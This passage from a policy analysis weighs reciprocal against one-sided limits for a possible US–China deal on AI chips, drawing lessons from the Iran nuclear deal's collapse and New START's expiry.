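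The other weakness of instalments is that small steps add up. No single month of restraint would do China much harm, but five years of it could leave the country far behind. Instalments protect each side better against sudden betrayal than against a gradual shift in power. A one-sided deal on attestation or location checks would slow China's progress only a little, so instalments would suit it better than a one-sided cap.

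Reciprocal deals can also use graduated penalties. Washington could respond to a minor Chinese breach by withholding some usage reports or closing one data centre to inspectors while still respecting limits on training. Negotiators would have to agree on these steps in advance, or Beijing might take them as the start of an American withdrawal.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the best-known recent exchange of limits for economic relief. Iran agreed to restrict its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and to accept closer inspection. In return, the United States, the European Union and the other powers in the deal lifted sanctions, but they did not limit their own nuclear programmes.

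The main sanctions relief began in January 2016, after the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The agency continued to report that Iran was observing the central limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the terms were too weak and too temporary. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the limits in stages. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade than the agreed 3.67 per cent. American forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to bring back United Nations sanctions.

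The United States, which had granted sanctions relief, left the Iran nuclear deal first, while Iran was still complying under inspection. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to remember this. Washington could restore sanctions within months, but Iran could not quickly replace the centrifuges and uranium it had given up. When the relief stopped, Iran responded by withdrawing its own concessions gradually, a form of enforcement that kept some leverage to bargain for the relief's return but did not save the deal.

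In June 2026 the United States and Iran tried a new exchange as part of an initial agreement to end a war. Under the draft that American officials read to journalists, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently, according to WPLG's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Waivers are easy to withdraw, which protects the United States but worries Iran. Deccan Chronicle's *Interim US-Iran Deal Leaves Tehran’s Nuclear Future Unresolved* (2026) reports that Iran would take immediate steps to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and could sell its oil without restrictions.

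The two sides soon disagreed about who had to act first. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said the deal gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no such plans, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Tehran wanted a final settlement before any visits, Yamaguchi and Gambrell reported in *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal* (2026). An exchange of chips for governance features could stall in the same way, with Washington waiting for proof from Huawei's chips and Beijing waiting for proof from Nvidia's.

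### New START

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, set the same limits for both countries. Each was allowed up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty took effect in February 2011, and the two governments extended it by five years in 2021.

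New START survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the first year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but its verification did not last as long as its limits. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits informally for another year, and Trump had called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia's foreign minister then said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two countries' strategic weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

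Mutual restraint after a treaty expires fits the theory that each side holds back because the other could respond. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could if Washington began a buildup. But restraint without inspections also depends on each side's own intelligence gathering, and satellites can count large missiles more easily than AI chips.

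New START set equal limits for the United States and Russia, but Washington was still dissatisfied with it. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, complained that it left out both Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. A chip deal could lose support for similar reasons if it covered training models but not running them, or if chips in a third country became important.

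China refused to join the nuclear talks. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that the United States and Russia had "special and primary responsibilities" to reduce their larger arsenals first. Beijing could make the same argument about AI chips, since America has many more of them. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no negotiations on new limits had begun by December, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

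### Why the two cases do not settle the question

| | Iran nuclear deal | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepted limits | Iran | Both countries |
| What the other side gave | Relief from sanctions | The same limits |
| Time before a party withdrew or suspended participation | A little over two years from the start of relief | 12 years |
| Who acted first | The United States withdrew | Russia suspended participation |
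| What happened next | Iran exceeded the limits in stages | Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits; the treaty expired three years later |

New START lasted longer than the Iran deal, but reciprocity was only one of several differences between them. The Senate approved New START as a treaty, while President Obama entered the Iran deal without a Senate vote, which made it easier for the next president to leave. Israel and most Republicans in Congress also strongly opposed the Iran deal, partly because it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

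The balance of power was different too. Russia could answer an American build-up with more warheads of its own, while Iran had no comparable response to renewed sanctions. If New START lasted because both sides could retaliate, a one-sided deal between two strong powers might also last, provided that China could hurt the United States by leaving. By the same reasoning, a deal between very unequal powers might fail even if it were reciprocal.

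Governments tend to exchange equal limits when both already have similar weapons, and to offer payment when one side is much weaker or has something the other wants it to give up. How long each type of deal lasts therefore partly reflects the relationships in which governments used it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty bound both sides, but it still ended when the United States withdrew over Russian violations.

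A chip deal would resemble each case in some respects. China, like Russia, is a nuclear power that could respond to an American breach by building more of the weapons or systems in question. But it is well behind the United States in computing power, so Washington would be tempted to treat it as a country it could pay and later stop paying.
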